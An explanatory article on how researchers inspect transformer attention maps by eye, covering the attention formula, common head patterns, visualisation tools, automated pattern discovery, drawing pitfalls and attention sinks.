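# Inspecting attention maps by eye: how experts find candidate patterns and how to rule out chance

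## What an attention map is and what counts as a pattern

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Part of each layer processes every token separately, and the other part, attention, lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes how much every token draws on every other token. These shares are called attention weights. An attention map is a table of all of one head's weights on one text. Researchers have inspected these maps since the first transformer to try to see what individual heads do.

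Even one input produces many maps. Most early work of this kind studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its smaller version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) obtained 1,920 maps for each input from the largest StarCoder2 model, which writes program code.

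### How a head computes one row

The calculation has changed little since Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find how much token *i* draws on token *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query of *i* and the key of *j*, meaning that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides this score by the square root of *d*, the length of the vectors, and then applies the softmax function to all the scores of token *i* together:

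$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is positive and each attending token's weights sum to 1. Dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, *d*, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would hamper training, so they divided the scores by √*d*.

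Suppose a head with vectors of length 4 processes the sentence "The cat chased mice", and the query of "mice" is (1, 2, 0, 1). With made-up keys, the row for "mice" is as follows.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| chased | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
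| mice | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

The score of "chased" is three times that of "cat", but its weight is more than seven times as large. Softmax exaggerates differences, which is one reason many maps look like a few dark cells on a pale background. The other three tokens have their own rows, and the four rows stacked in reading order make up the map. In a heatmap, each row represents the token that attends, each column represents a token that receives attention, and darker cells show larger weights. Some tools draw the same numbers as lines between two copies of the text.

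Each row has to sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention weight even when nothing in the text is relevant. The weight then often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little to the output.

Which tokens can receive weight in a row depends on the model. In BERT, every token can attend to the whole text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and most models since then predict the next token, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vig (2019) notes in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* that the formulas differ only in the range of the sum, which covers the whole text for BERT and stops at the current position for GPT-2. In practice, a model like GPT-2 sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Its map is therefore a triangle, with everything above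 and to the right of the diagonal empty.

The empty half also changes the weights in the other half. Suppose that "cat" has scaled scores of 1, 0, 2 and 1 for the four tokens. If "cat" can attend to all four, it gives "The" a weight of 0.20, and most of the rest goes to "chased". If it can attend only to "The" and itself, the same scores give "The" a weight of 0.73. The first token of the text can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever the head has learned. For this reason, dark cells in the top left corner of a triangular map mean very little.

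### What the map leaves out

Once the head has the weights, it multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through one more learned matrix, and adds the output to the vector of the attending token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues rearranged this arithmetic and found that a head has two parts that researchers can study separately. The query-key part determines where a token attends, and the value-output part determines what the head copies from there and how that changes the model's prediction.

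In one example from Elhage and colleagues, a head in a small model can learn, through its query-key part, to attend from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep". Its value-output part then makes "mind" and "bay" more likely as the next word, which helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the value-output part uses only the token that receives the attention, not the one that attends, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often found bugs of this sort. The map shows the attention from "in" to "keep" as a dark cell, but it doesn't show which next words the head makes more likely.

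An attention map shows only the query-key part of an attention head's computation, so two heads with identical maps can affect the output quite differently.

### The shapes on a heatmap

Patterns that depend only on token position are the easiest to see. The main diagonal of the map shows each token's attention to itself. A head that attends to the preceding token produces a line one cell to the left of the diagonal. A head that attends to the following token produces a line one cell to the right, which is possible only in a model that reads in both directions. *SANVis* (2019), a visualisation tool for translation models, displays all three patterns. Such heads seldom put all their attention on one position. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues averaged BERT's maps over 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found four heads that put more than half of their attention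 on the preceding token and five that did so for the following one, mostly in the earlier layers. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 that attends mainly to the preceding token.

The line can also lie further from the diagonal. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines lines parallel to the diagonal in three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Some are fewer than five tokens from it, and others are more than 1,000. The distant lines have average weights of about 0.001, too faint to notice on an ordinary colour scale.

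A vertical stripe means that many tokens attend to the same one. In BERT this is usually one of two special markers, which preprocessing adds at the start of the text and after each passage. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention went to the separator marker. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token input with two separators, they would receive about 1/64 of it. In models that see only earlier tokens, the stripe tends to be at the far left, on the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a large majority of heads in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, show either this first-token stripe or a diagonal. A stripe doesn't necessarily mark an important word. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues checked whether stripes fell on nouns, verbs, subjects, objects or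 negations, and found that they fell almost exclusively on the special markers.

Blocks are dark squares along the diagonal that appear when tokens attend within their own sentence. Kovaleva and colleagues saw them in tasks where BERT reads a pair of sentences. When the tokens of one sentence attend to the other, the dark areas lie off the diagonal, in a pattern Vig describes as a cross-hatch. Other heads spread their attention so evenly that the map is an almost uniform grey. Clark and colleagues found these mainly in BERT's lower layers, where they typically give no single word more than a tenth of their attention.

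The other patterns depend on what the tokens are, so their shape changes with the text. A head that links matching tokens darkens a cell wherever a word recurs. A syntactic head, which connects grammatically related words, darkens scattered cells whose distance from the diagonal varies with the sentence. In BERT's head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), the direct object of a verb attends to the verb, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Its map is a vertical stripe with a few gaps, and in those rows the dark cell is elsewhere. An inspector who sees only the stripe will mistake it for a separator head. Kovaleva and colleagues put all maps without a distinct shape into a class they called heterogeneous, and guessed that linguistic structure was most likely to be found there. They labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and used it to estimate that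 between 32% and 61% of maps fell into this class, depending on the task. That is an upper limit on how many could carry such structure, since an irregular map may not carry any.

Induction heads lie somewhere between the two groups. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the sequence A B … A, it attends from the second A to B, and its value-output part makes B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) illustrates this with a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "The cat"; the head then promotes "sat on the mat". On ordinary prose, the map shows scattered cells, plus a stripe on the first token, which the head attends to when there is no match. On a text that repeats itself, the cells form a line parallel to the diagonal. If the repeated stretch is seven tokens long, the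 line runs six tokens back. A matching-token head would produce a line seven tokens back, and the two are hard to tell apart by eye.

The match need not be exact, either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's tool for browsing heads, describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches words by sound, attending from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". The head copies the line break, as a literal induction head would, so it differs from one only in its query-key part.

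At this stage all of these are candidate patterns, meaning regularities that someone thinks they see. A description such as "it attends to related words" fits almost any map, so a candidate can be tested only once it is stated as a predicate, a yes-or-no rule on pairs of tokens. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, does something similar for purely geometric patterns, using a grid of ones and zeros to mark the cells where a shape allows weight. Such a grid can express a band or a block, but "the second token is the verb of the first" needs a rule that refers to the words.

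### Where the practice came from, and two ways to go wrong

People have inspected attention maps by eye since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues printed maps in their appendix and remarked that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence; one of them, Llion Jones, built the first widely used viewer. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, examined models that translate English into seven languages and reported heads that attend to the word itself, the previous word, the next word and the end of the sentence. In 2019 Vig adapted Jones's viewer to BERT and GPT-2 under the name BertViz, and the BERT studies of that year began to measure the patterns people saw. *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (Li, Xiao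 and colleagues, 2021) made human inspection a fixed step in a procedure that discovers patterns in BERT-based models, then builds them into smaller models and back into the original one, with gains in accuracy and efficiency. In June 2026 the website Neuronpedia made more than 36,000 heads from 37 models available to browse, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

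Katzy and colleagues object that manual inspection does not scale and can miss new or subtle behaviour, and they train an image model to sort the maps instead. In their survey *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) warn that published visualisations often rest on cherry-picked examples and are not definitive evidence. Both complaints seem right, but looking still offers hypotheses that nobody had thought to test. A test for direct objects can find only heads that track direct objects. Luger and colleagues write that "there's intuition that only comes from looking". They looked at a head already known for measuring the width of a line of text, and noticed that it also linked the pieces of words and years that the tokenizer had split.

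A candidate pattern found by eye may be an accident of what the inspector happened to look at. With 144 heads and a free choice of sentences, some map will resemble almost any pattern, and selecting which maps to show makes this worse. Raganato and Tiedemann, for example, could not display every head, so they concentrated on high weights that were "visually interpretable". Elhage and colleagues first showed their induction heads on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and cautioned that one passage could not give much confidence. They then fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together does not help, and the heads still attended to the hypothesized positions.

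The other failure is misreading a real pattern. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd", as if it linked basketball teams to their players. But the same head did not attend from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is better known as a Net. So they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the five was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. At least for places, the head picks out what does not belong, which is close to the opposite of what the Knicks example suggested.

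Fresh text can reveal that a pattern was an accident, but not that the inspector misread it, because a misread pattern produces the same dark cell every time. To catch a misreading, the inspector needs a text on which the rival readings predict different cells. In the worked row above, "mice" gave 0.76 of its attention to "chased", which is both the preceding token and the verb that takes "mice" as its object. In "The cat chased small mice", a preceding-token head would move that weight to "small", while an object-to-verb head would keep it on "chased".

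## Choosing the heads, texts and tools

A model produces a new set of attention maps for each text, so nobody can look at all of them. The smaller BERT produces 144 maps per text and the larger one 384, while the three StarCoder2 models that Katzy and colleagues studied produce 720, 1,152 and 1,920. At ten seconds a map, viewing the maps for one text takes 24 minutes for the smaller BERT and more than five hours for the largest StarCoder2. Every inspection therefore covers only a sample. The inspector chooses the heads, texts and tool, and each choice affects which patterns are easy to find or miss.

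### Which heads

The simplest option is to view every head at once as a thumbnail. BertViz, Vig's viewer, can show one row of thumbnails per layer, and clicking one enlarges it. This avoids choosing heads in advance, but the tokens are unreadable at that size, so only patterns with a bold outline stand out. A preceding-token head is easy to spot, but a syntactic head looks like scattered dots. The number of heads is also a problem. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) put all 144 heads of a model on one screen, and one of the researchers interviewed for the paper worried that this "might be overwhelming".

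An inspector can instead start with the heads that matter most to the model's performance. Measuring this exactly means removing each head in turn and running the model again. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *T3-Vis*, estimate it from gradients. A gradient is the slope of the model's error, or loss, with respect to one parameter: how fast the loss changes as that parameter moves. Removing a head amounts to setting its parameters *w*₁, *w*₂, … to zero. If the loss *L* kept its present slope all the way there, it would change by

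$$L_{\text{removed}} - L \approx -\sum_k w_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. Suppose a head had two parameters, 0.5 and −2, with gradients of 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.1 and −0.2, which sum to −0.1, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.1. The T3-Vis appendix describes its score more loosely, as the gradient summed over all of a head's parameters. Anyone who reimplements it should check whether the code also multiplies by the parameter values.

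The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for every head. But its estimates are crude, because the loss seldom keeps the same slope over such a long step. Li and colleagues left out the second derivatives that would correct for this because they take too long to compute. The score can also undervalue heads with overlapping functions, since removing just one may barely affect the model's performance.

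A head's importance also depends on the task. In their later study of pattern discovery, Li and colleagues found that a few heads dominated when BERT picked sentences for a summary. Heads linking matching tokens stood out more in that task than in dividing a text into topics. An inspector who chooses heads by importance score will miss one with a clear pattern if the model doesn't use it for the task. Li and colleagues took the top three heads in each layer instead of the top 36 overall, which at least ensured that they looked at every layer.

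HeadVis ranks heads by their behavior rather than their importance. Luger and colleagues compute several metrics for every head and look first at the heads with extreme values, which they can often interpret. One metric is the induction score, the average weight a head gives to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Earlier work computed this score on repeated random strings, while Luger and colleagues compute it on ordinary text.

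But such a metric tests for a specific pattern, so somebody must have thought of that pattern beforehand. The induction score, for example, counts only exact matches, so it doesn't track the matching by sound or meaning that Luger and colleagues found in induction heads in the later layers of Claude Haiku 3.5. While a high score is a good reason to inspect a head, a head with a low score may also be worth inspecting.

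### Which texts

Randomly chosen texts show what a head usually does, but they can easily miss what it does rarely. If a construction occurs in one text in a hundred, five random texts have about a 5% chance of including it, and 200 have about an 87% chance. Li and colleagues read five texts per task, while Yeh and colleagues plotted 200 sentences from each dataset. Random samples also overrepresent common words relative to rare ones, because a few words make up much of any text (Zipf's law). Yeh and colleagues think a few thousand tokens are enough to reveal large-scale patterns, but they suggest trying other sampling methods to reduce this bias.

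Hand-written texts allow comparisons that random text would almost never contain. Vig gave GPT-2 a sentence in which a doctor asks a nurse a question, followed by "She" in one version and "He" in the other. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor", which suggests that the model links the jobs to genders. Only the pronoun differed between the versions, so nothing else in the text could explain the change.

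But whoever writes the text also limits what can be found. Katzy and colleagues object that hand-made prompts remove the irrelevant material that surrounds any real task, so findings may not carry over. Luger and colleagues similarly conclude from their own cases that a head's behavior on a narrow task rarely matches its behavior across all kinds of text. They looked at a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions, and none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question.

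As a compromise, Katzy and colleagues take real Java files and use a parser to find every place where the same kind of item occurs, such as a number or a closing bracket. They then have the model fill in the item. This gives thousands of comparable cases that keep the clutter of real code. The method works well for program code because its grammar is strict. Parsers for ordinary language make more mistakes, and Katzy and colleagues don't know how much these would matter.

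The last common choice is to search a large collection for the texts in which a head gives its highest weights, as HeadVis does for every head. This is the quickest way to see a rare behaviour. For a head that responds only to years, the search will return texts full of years. But it shows only the head's strongest responses, so if a head has two behaviours and one always produces higher weights, the other may never reach the top of the list. Luger and colleagues raise the possibility that a behaviour could be spread across the weaker responses of many heads, each of which looks easy to interpret from its strongest responses. They have no confirmed example in a real language model, and an inspector who reads only the top texts could not find one. It seems sensible to also read some texts from the middle of the ranking.

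Researchers can also examine a head without using any text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiply a head's value-output matrix by the model's tables of token vectors. This produces a grid with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry scores how strongly the head promotes the column's token when it reads the row's token. If "Paris" has one of the highest scores in the row for "France", and the same is true of most other countries and their capitals, the head maps countries to capitals.

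Elhelo and Geva tested 20 such relations in six models. In Pythia 12B, an open model, removing the heads they had identified for capitals cut accuracy on capital questions from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. In the smallest GPT-2, they also found 25 heads that earlier analyses of particular tasks had not reported. These heads copy names, map countries to capitals, or suppress such outputs. So choosing texts for one task can miss much of what heads do. Elhelo and Geva's grid can suggest which heads to inspect, but it can't replace the attention map because it covers only what a head writes, not where it attends. It also can't express a pattern such as "the preceding token", and it works less well in early layers, where many of the positional heads are.

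### What the tools put on screen

The tools differ mainly in how many texts they show together and in how much they help with choosing heads.

| Tool | Main display | Texts shown together | Help with choosing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz (2019) | Lines between two copies of a text, thumbnails of all heads, or the entries of query and key vectors | One | Thumbnails |
| exBERT (2019) | Curves between tokens, with similar passages from a labelled book | One, plus 50 matches | None; the user selects heads |
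| T3-Vis (2021) | Grid of heads with importance scores or heatmaps | One, or an average over the dataset | Importance score |
| AttentionViz (2023) | Scatter plots of queries and keys for every head | 200 sentences | Shape of each plot |
| HeadVis (2026) | Scatter plot of heads, then texts with each token coloured by its highest weight | Many, grouped by highest weight | Choice of metrics |

BertViz is the most direct tool. Its third view traces one row of the map back to the individual entries of the query and key vectors. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance and saw that nearly all tokens had very similar queries, so the head's attention hardly depended on the content of the text. But BertViz shows one text at a time, so the inspector must compare texts from memory.

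exBERT, by Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, tackles that problem with a search. The user selects a token and one or more heads, and the tool finds the 50 places in a reference text where those heads produced the most similar output. It then counts the grammatical labels of the matched words and of the words they attend to most. For one BERT head that seemed to attend to the following word, all 50 matches did so. The counts also corrected a first impression. In layer 5, the selected word attended most to its verb's direct object in 18 of 50 matches, but when Hoover and colleagues went through the heads one by one, none looked for direct objects on its own. They recovered the pattern only from two heads together, which still confused objects with words such as "the". The reference text was a single novel, *The Wizard of Oz*, and the matches resemble the starting example by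 design, so 50 out of 50 is weaker evidence than 50 random sentences would be.

The tool T3-Vis was based on interviews with five language researchers. Another 20 saw a demonstration, and most of their praise was for how it displays attention in longer documents, where lines drawn between words become hard to follow. It can also average a head's map over a whole dataset. Averaging preserves patterns that depend on position, such as a diagonal, which falls in the same place every time, but it blurs patterns that depend on the words, because their place changes from text to text. An inspector who looks only at averages will therefore conclude that most heads are positional.

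Yeh and colleagues also began by interviewing four doctoral students and a professor. All five wanted to understand what different heads do, and four wanted to spot irregular behaviour. Their tool, AttentionViz, draws the queries and keys of 200 sentences as points on one plot, so that tokens which attend to each other should lie close together. To make this work, the tool moves and rescales the two clouds of points until they overlap, which doesn't change any attention weight. Adding the same vector to every key adds the same amount to every score in a row, and softmax cancels it out. Multiplying all queries by a number and dividing all keys by it leaves the dot products unchanged.

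After these adjustments, distance and score had an average correlation of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always goes with a higher score. Yeh and colleagues found that heads whose queries and keys formed spirals or small clumps usually attended by position, and that heads whose queries and keys overlapped heavily usually linked a token to itself and to its other occurrences.

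These correlations are for the original 64-entry vectors. Flattening the vectors to two dimensions distorts the distances again, and one expert asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Because of this distortion, it is reasonable to treat a spiral as a cue to open the head's actual maps, which AttentionViz shows alongside the plot.

AttentionViz can also hide the first token or the separators and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This helps reveal patterns that an attention sink obscures, but it can make small weights look large. If the hidden first token had 0.95 of a row's attention, a weight of 0.03 elsewhere in the row appears as 0.60.

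Tools and papers don't all number heads the same way, so someone who looks up a published head under the wrong convention will inspect a different one. exBERT, for example, counts layers and heads from zero, which makes its head 2-0 the first head of the third layer.

### Working through a head in HeadVis

Luger and colleagues describe a typical session, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Plot all heads on two metrics, such as layer and induction score, and pick one at an extreme.
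2. Open the texts in which this head gives its highest weights. The colour of each token shows the largest weight it gives to any other token. Pressing a key switches to the largest weight it receives.
3. Choose a strongly coloured token, guess where it attends, and only then hover over it to see. Repeat this over several texts.
4. Select one pair of tokens and ask for attributions. These break the head's score for the pair, and its output, into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's vectors that a separate network has learned to pick out and that often have a recognisable meaning.

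The guess in the third step is easy to skip, but it may be the most useful habit in the list, because people can nearly always think of a reason once they have seen where a token attends. A wrong guess shows that their rule is incomplete.

The fourth step uses information beyond the attention map. For "gleam" and "dream", it showed that the head was matching a sound at the end of a line. The tokens alone would have fit several explanations. But this step explains only one pair at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that if a head attends to one kind of token when that kind is present and to another kind otherwise, studying single pairs would not reveal it.

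HeadVis also lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention in each head, and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs so that users can see whether they fall into separate groups. Separate groups suggest that the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours. Luger and colleagues use the plot to form hypotheses rather than test them, because it shows only the few directions in which the vectors vary most, and these may not be the ones that affect attention.

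The session went smoothly for induction heads and for an early head with three distinct behaviours. It went less well in the middle layers, where the texts gave only a vague sense of what a head was doing. One reason is that the vector at a token also contains information that earlier heads wrote there. A head may attend to the word "a" because of a country mentioned several words before, and an observer can't see that by looking at "a" alone.

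Anthropic publicly released only the part of the tool that runs in a browser. Users must supply the programs that compute metrics and attributions for their own model, and Luger and colleagues suggest having Claude write them. Users of the released version also can't enter their own text or rank all heads by how much they attend between two chosen tokens, though the researchers relied on both functions. A ready-made demonstration covers every head of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and some heads of Haiku 3.5.

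### Letting a machine look first

Kovaleva and colleagues made an early attempt to automate part of the inspection. They sorted their hand-labelled maps into five classes: vertical stripes, diagonals, a mix of the two, blocks, and everything else. Their eight-layer image classifier reproduced these labels with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, and a perfect score is 1. They ran the classifier on up to 1,000 examples for each task, far more than anyone would label by hand. This method could count known shapes but not discover new ones, because any unfamiliar shape went into the fifth class.

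Katzy and colleagues removed the need for labels with AP-MAE, a masked autoencoder, which is a network that learns by filling in the missing parts of an image. They cut each input to 256 tokens, so every attention map was a 256-by-256 image, and divided each map into an eight-by-eight grid of patches. StarCoder2 attends only to earlier tokens, so they discarded the 28 patches above the diagonal, which were empty. They then hid half of the remaining patches and trained the network to restore them. To do this well, the network has to learn which shapes tend to occur in attention maps. It summarises each map as a list of 512 numbers.

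Before training, they took the logarithm of every weight, because a few tokens receive most of the weight in any head. This shrinks the gaps between large and small values but keeps their order. To show that the step was necessary, they trained an otherwise identical network without it, and the patches it restored were corrupted. Taking the logarithm also helps people see faint weights when they inspect a map by eye.

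Katzy and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three StarCoder2 models. Training used 72 million maps and took less than 100 hours of processor time on A100 chips. They used only maps from correct predictions, in case abnormal maps disrupted the training. Each network also worked on the other two models, whose maps it had not seen. Reconstruction errors were 0.0071 to 0.0076 on a network's own model and 0.0076 to 0.0101 on the others.

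For the search, they collected 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks, such as filling in a variable name, an operator or the end of a line. One task used random tokens as a control. This gave between 79 million and 211 million maps per model, too many to compare with one another, so they grouped each head's maps separately, about 110,000 at a time. The algorithm they used puts similar summaries together and determines the number of groups from the data. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few groups, while many in the 7-billion-parameter model had a wide variety, especially in later layers. Someone who inspects one of these more varied heads on five texts may well see only one of its patterns.

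Katzy and colleagues then looked at examples from the groups by eye. Some showed familiar diagonals and stripes. Others contained squares with strong diagonals, at different sizes in different heads, which they believe nobody had documented before. The squares did not appear on the random tokens, so they are a promising lead, but nobody has yet worked out what these heads do. The algorithm did not group two clear examples of squares together, because the network compares whole images and does not recognise the same pattern at another size.

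To test whether the groups carry any information about the model's behaviour, they trained a classifier to predict whether StarCoder2's completion was right. Its only input was the group each head's map belonged to. Half of the sampled completions were correct, so guessing would score about 50%. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% for the hardest tasks to just over 70% for predicting the end of a line in the largest model. The shapes of the maps therefore carry some information about success, but very little for variable names and text strings. The classifier relied mostly on a few heads, which differed by task, and an inspector could use those as a shortlist.

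### What people add, and whether they agree

Li and colleagues considered automating their search by scoring every head against a list of rules prepared in advance. They decided against it because the space of possible rules is infinite, and a person can notice a pattern that nobody would have put on the list. AP-MAE weakens this argument because it needs no list. But it processes only the attention weights, not the text, so a person still has to read the tokens and work out the rule. The two approaches can be combined by using AP-MAE to search millions of maps for heads with recurring shapes, then having a person read a few dozen of those maps. Katzy and colleagues recommend AP-MAE as this kind of filter.

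Li and colleagues spent less than an hour per task on the human part of the work, and read fewer than half of the tokens in each text. They did not measure how many more patterns a longer search would have found, which they say would require extensive user studies.

No published study seems to have measured whether two people who inspect the same attention maps see the same patterns. Kovaleva and colleagues give no figure for agreement between the people who labelled their maps, although their classifier could only be as consistent as those labels. Yeh and colleagues report that two of the four experts in their second round of interviews independently noticed that many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token. That is encouraging, but a stripe on the first token is about the easiest pattern to see.

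The closest thing to a proper test used lists of the tokens that each head promotes, not attention maps. Elhelo and Geva had the language model GPT-4o describe 2,224 heads from these lists, and it reported a pattern in 62% of them. When they compared its answers with human judgment, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges on whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. If the judges and GPT-4o had each seen a pattern in 62% of heads, they would have agreed on 53% by chance, so 80% is decent but not overwhelming.

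Until someone runs such a study on maps, a claim that rests on one person's reading has an unknown error rate. A small version takes little effort, since it only requires two people to describe the same 30 or 40 heads separately, before discussing them, and report how often they agreed.

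## What a high attention weight does and does not show

Two people can agree on what an attention map shows and still be wrong about what the head does. The drawing may hide some of the map's numbers even if they are correct, or a large weight may have little effect on the head's output. Most of these problems are fairly simple to check for.

### How the drawing changes the pattern

The weights in one map often range from almost 1 to less than 0.01, so the colour scale determines which weights a reader notices. The two drawings below show a made-up head processing "The cat chased mice" followed by a separator marker. Both use the same five shades, from a dot to a solid block. Each shade covers a fifth of the range from 0 to 1 on the linear scale, and a factor of about 2.5, starting at 0.01, on the logarithmic scale.

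| Attending token | Weights on The, cat, chased, mice, separator | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.95 | `· · · · █` | `· · · · █` |
| cat | 0.01, 0.01, 0.06, 0.01, 0.91 | `· · · · █` | `· · ░ · █` |
| chased | 0.01, 0.03, 0.01, 0.05, 0.90 | `· · · · █` | `· ░ · ░ █` |
| mice | 0.01, 0.01, 0.15, 0.02, 0.81 | `· · · · █` | `· · ▒ · █` |
| separator | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.96 | `· · · · █` | `· · · · █` |

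On the linear scale, the head seems to attend only to the separator. The logarithmic scale shows that "mice" also attends to its verb. But it also darkens weights of 0.03 and 0.05, which may mean nothing, and makes 0.15 look only two shades lighter than 0.81, which is more than five times as large. Drawing the map both ways and reading the number in any cell that matters helps. Line drawings, like linear heatmaps, can hide small weights, and some lines in the figures that Clark and colleagues published are too faint to see.

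Some plotting programs give the darkest colour to the largest weight in each map. An almost even map, with weights between 0.007 and 0.009, then looks as sharp as one with weights between 0 and 0.9. Using one fixed colour scale for all maps prevents this.

Averaging over heads can completely hide a pattern. If one of a layer's 12 heads gives a verb 0.90 of its attention and the other 11 give it 0.02 each, the average is about 0.09. The averaged map would show the same value if all 12 heads gave the verb 0.09, so the two cases can only be told apart by looking at each head's map separately.

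Joining word pieces into words also changes the map, though less obviously. BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in the data that Clark and colleagues used. To get one row and one column per word, they added up the weights that a word's pieces received and averaged the weights that its pieces gave. The rows still sum to 1, but a word whose three pieces each receive 0.10 now looks darker than a one-piece word at 0.25. Joining also makes the pattern of a preceding-token head look much weaker than it is. Suppose "the tokenizer" is split into "the", "token" and "izer". In such a head, "izer" gives all its attention to "token", and "token" gives all its attention to "the". After joining, "tokenizer" gives half of its attention to itself and half to "the". It therefore helps to look at the map of the pieces before interpreting the map of the words.

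Hiding special tokens also makes a map easier to read but removes some information. Clark and colleagues left the separator token out of their picture of head 9-6, which links prepositions with their objects. The remaining lines could represent most of the head's attention or very little of it, and a reader can't tell which unless the caption states how much went to the hidden token. Rogers and colleagues object to analyses that exclude special tokens altogether, because if attention to those tokens matters when the model runs, the weights between words are not enough to draw conclusions from.

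### Attention sinks

Clark and colleagues favored the explanation that BERT's separator stripe appears when a head's function doesn't apply to the current word, as happens in head 8-10 for words that are not nouns. They also considered whether the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If it did, the separator should attend broadly over the passage, but in the heads concerned it gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator.

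To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much a small change in the weight would change the error. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, these gradients become very small, so attending slightly more or less to the separator barely changes the error. This is good evidence that the separator serves as a resting place for attention. It doesn't show that the model could do without that resting place, because a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

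The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) groups this finding with the first-token stripes of later language models. These stripes are so common that finding one reveals little about a particular head. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% to 63% of heads are sinks across five sizes of Pythia, although its table gives 67% for the largest model. The paper labels a head a sink if the last position of short synthetic texts gives the first token an average weight of at least 0.30 and no other pattern is clearly stronger. A head with this label may therefore put most of its attention elsewhere.

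Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, instead required the weight on the first token to be at least 30 times a baseline for other positions, which is a weight of only about 0.11 on 256-token texts. By this standard, 52% to 81% of heads were first-token heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. The two criteria give different results for Pythia 160M, where Bayat Makou and colleagues label 57% of heads as sinks, while *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which uses the 30-times rule, reports 43%. For Pythia 1B, they nearly agree, at 56% and 54%. Sink heads appear to be less common in image generators. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) found that a single position dominated only about 3% to 5% of heads in each of three models.

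The first token attracts so much attention partly because its vector becomes extremely long, which makes it easy for a head to pick out. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps around layer 2, where the length of that token's vector also jumps. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in layer 2 of Mistral-7B, where the vectors of the first token and the first line break are hundreds of times longer than the median, while those of later line breaks are ordinary. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that heads with longer query and key vectors form stronger sinks, apparently because they have more room to separate the sink's key from the others.

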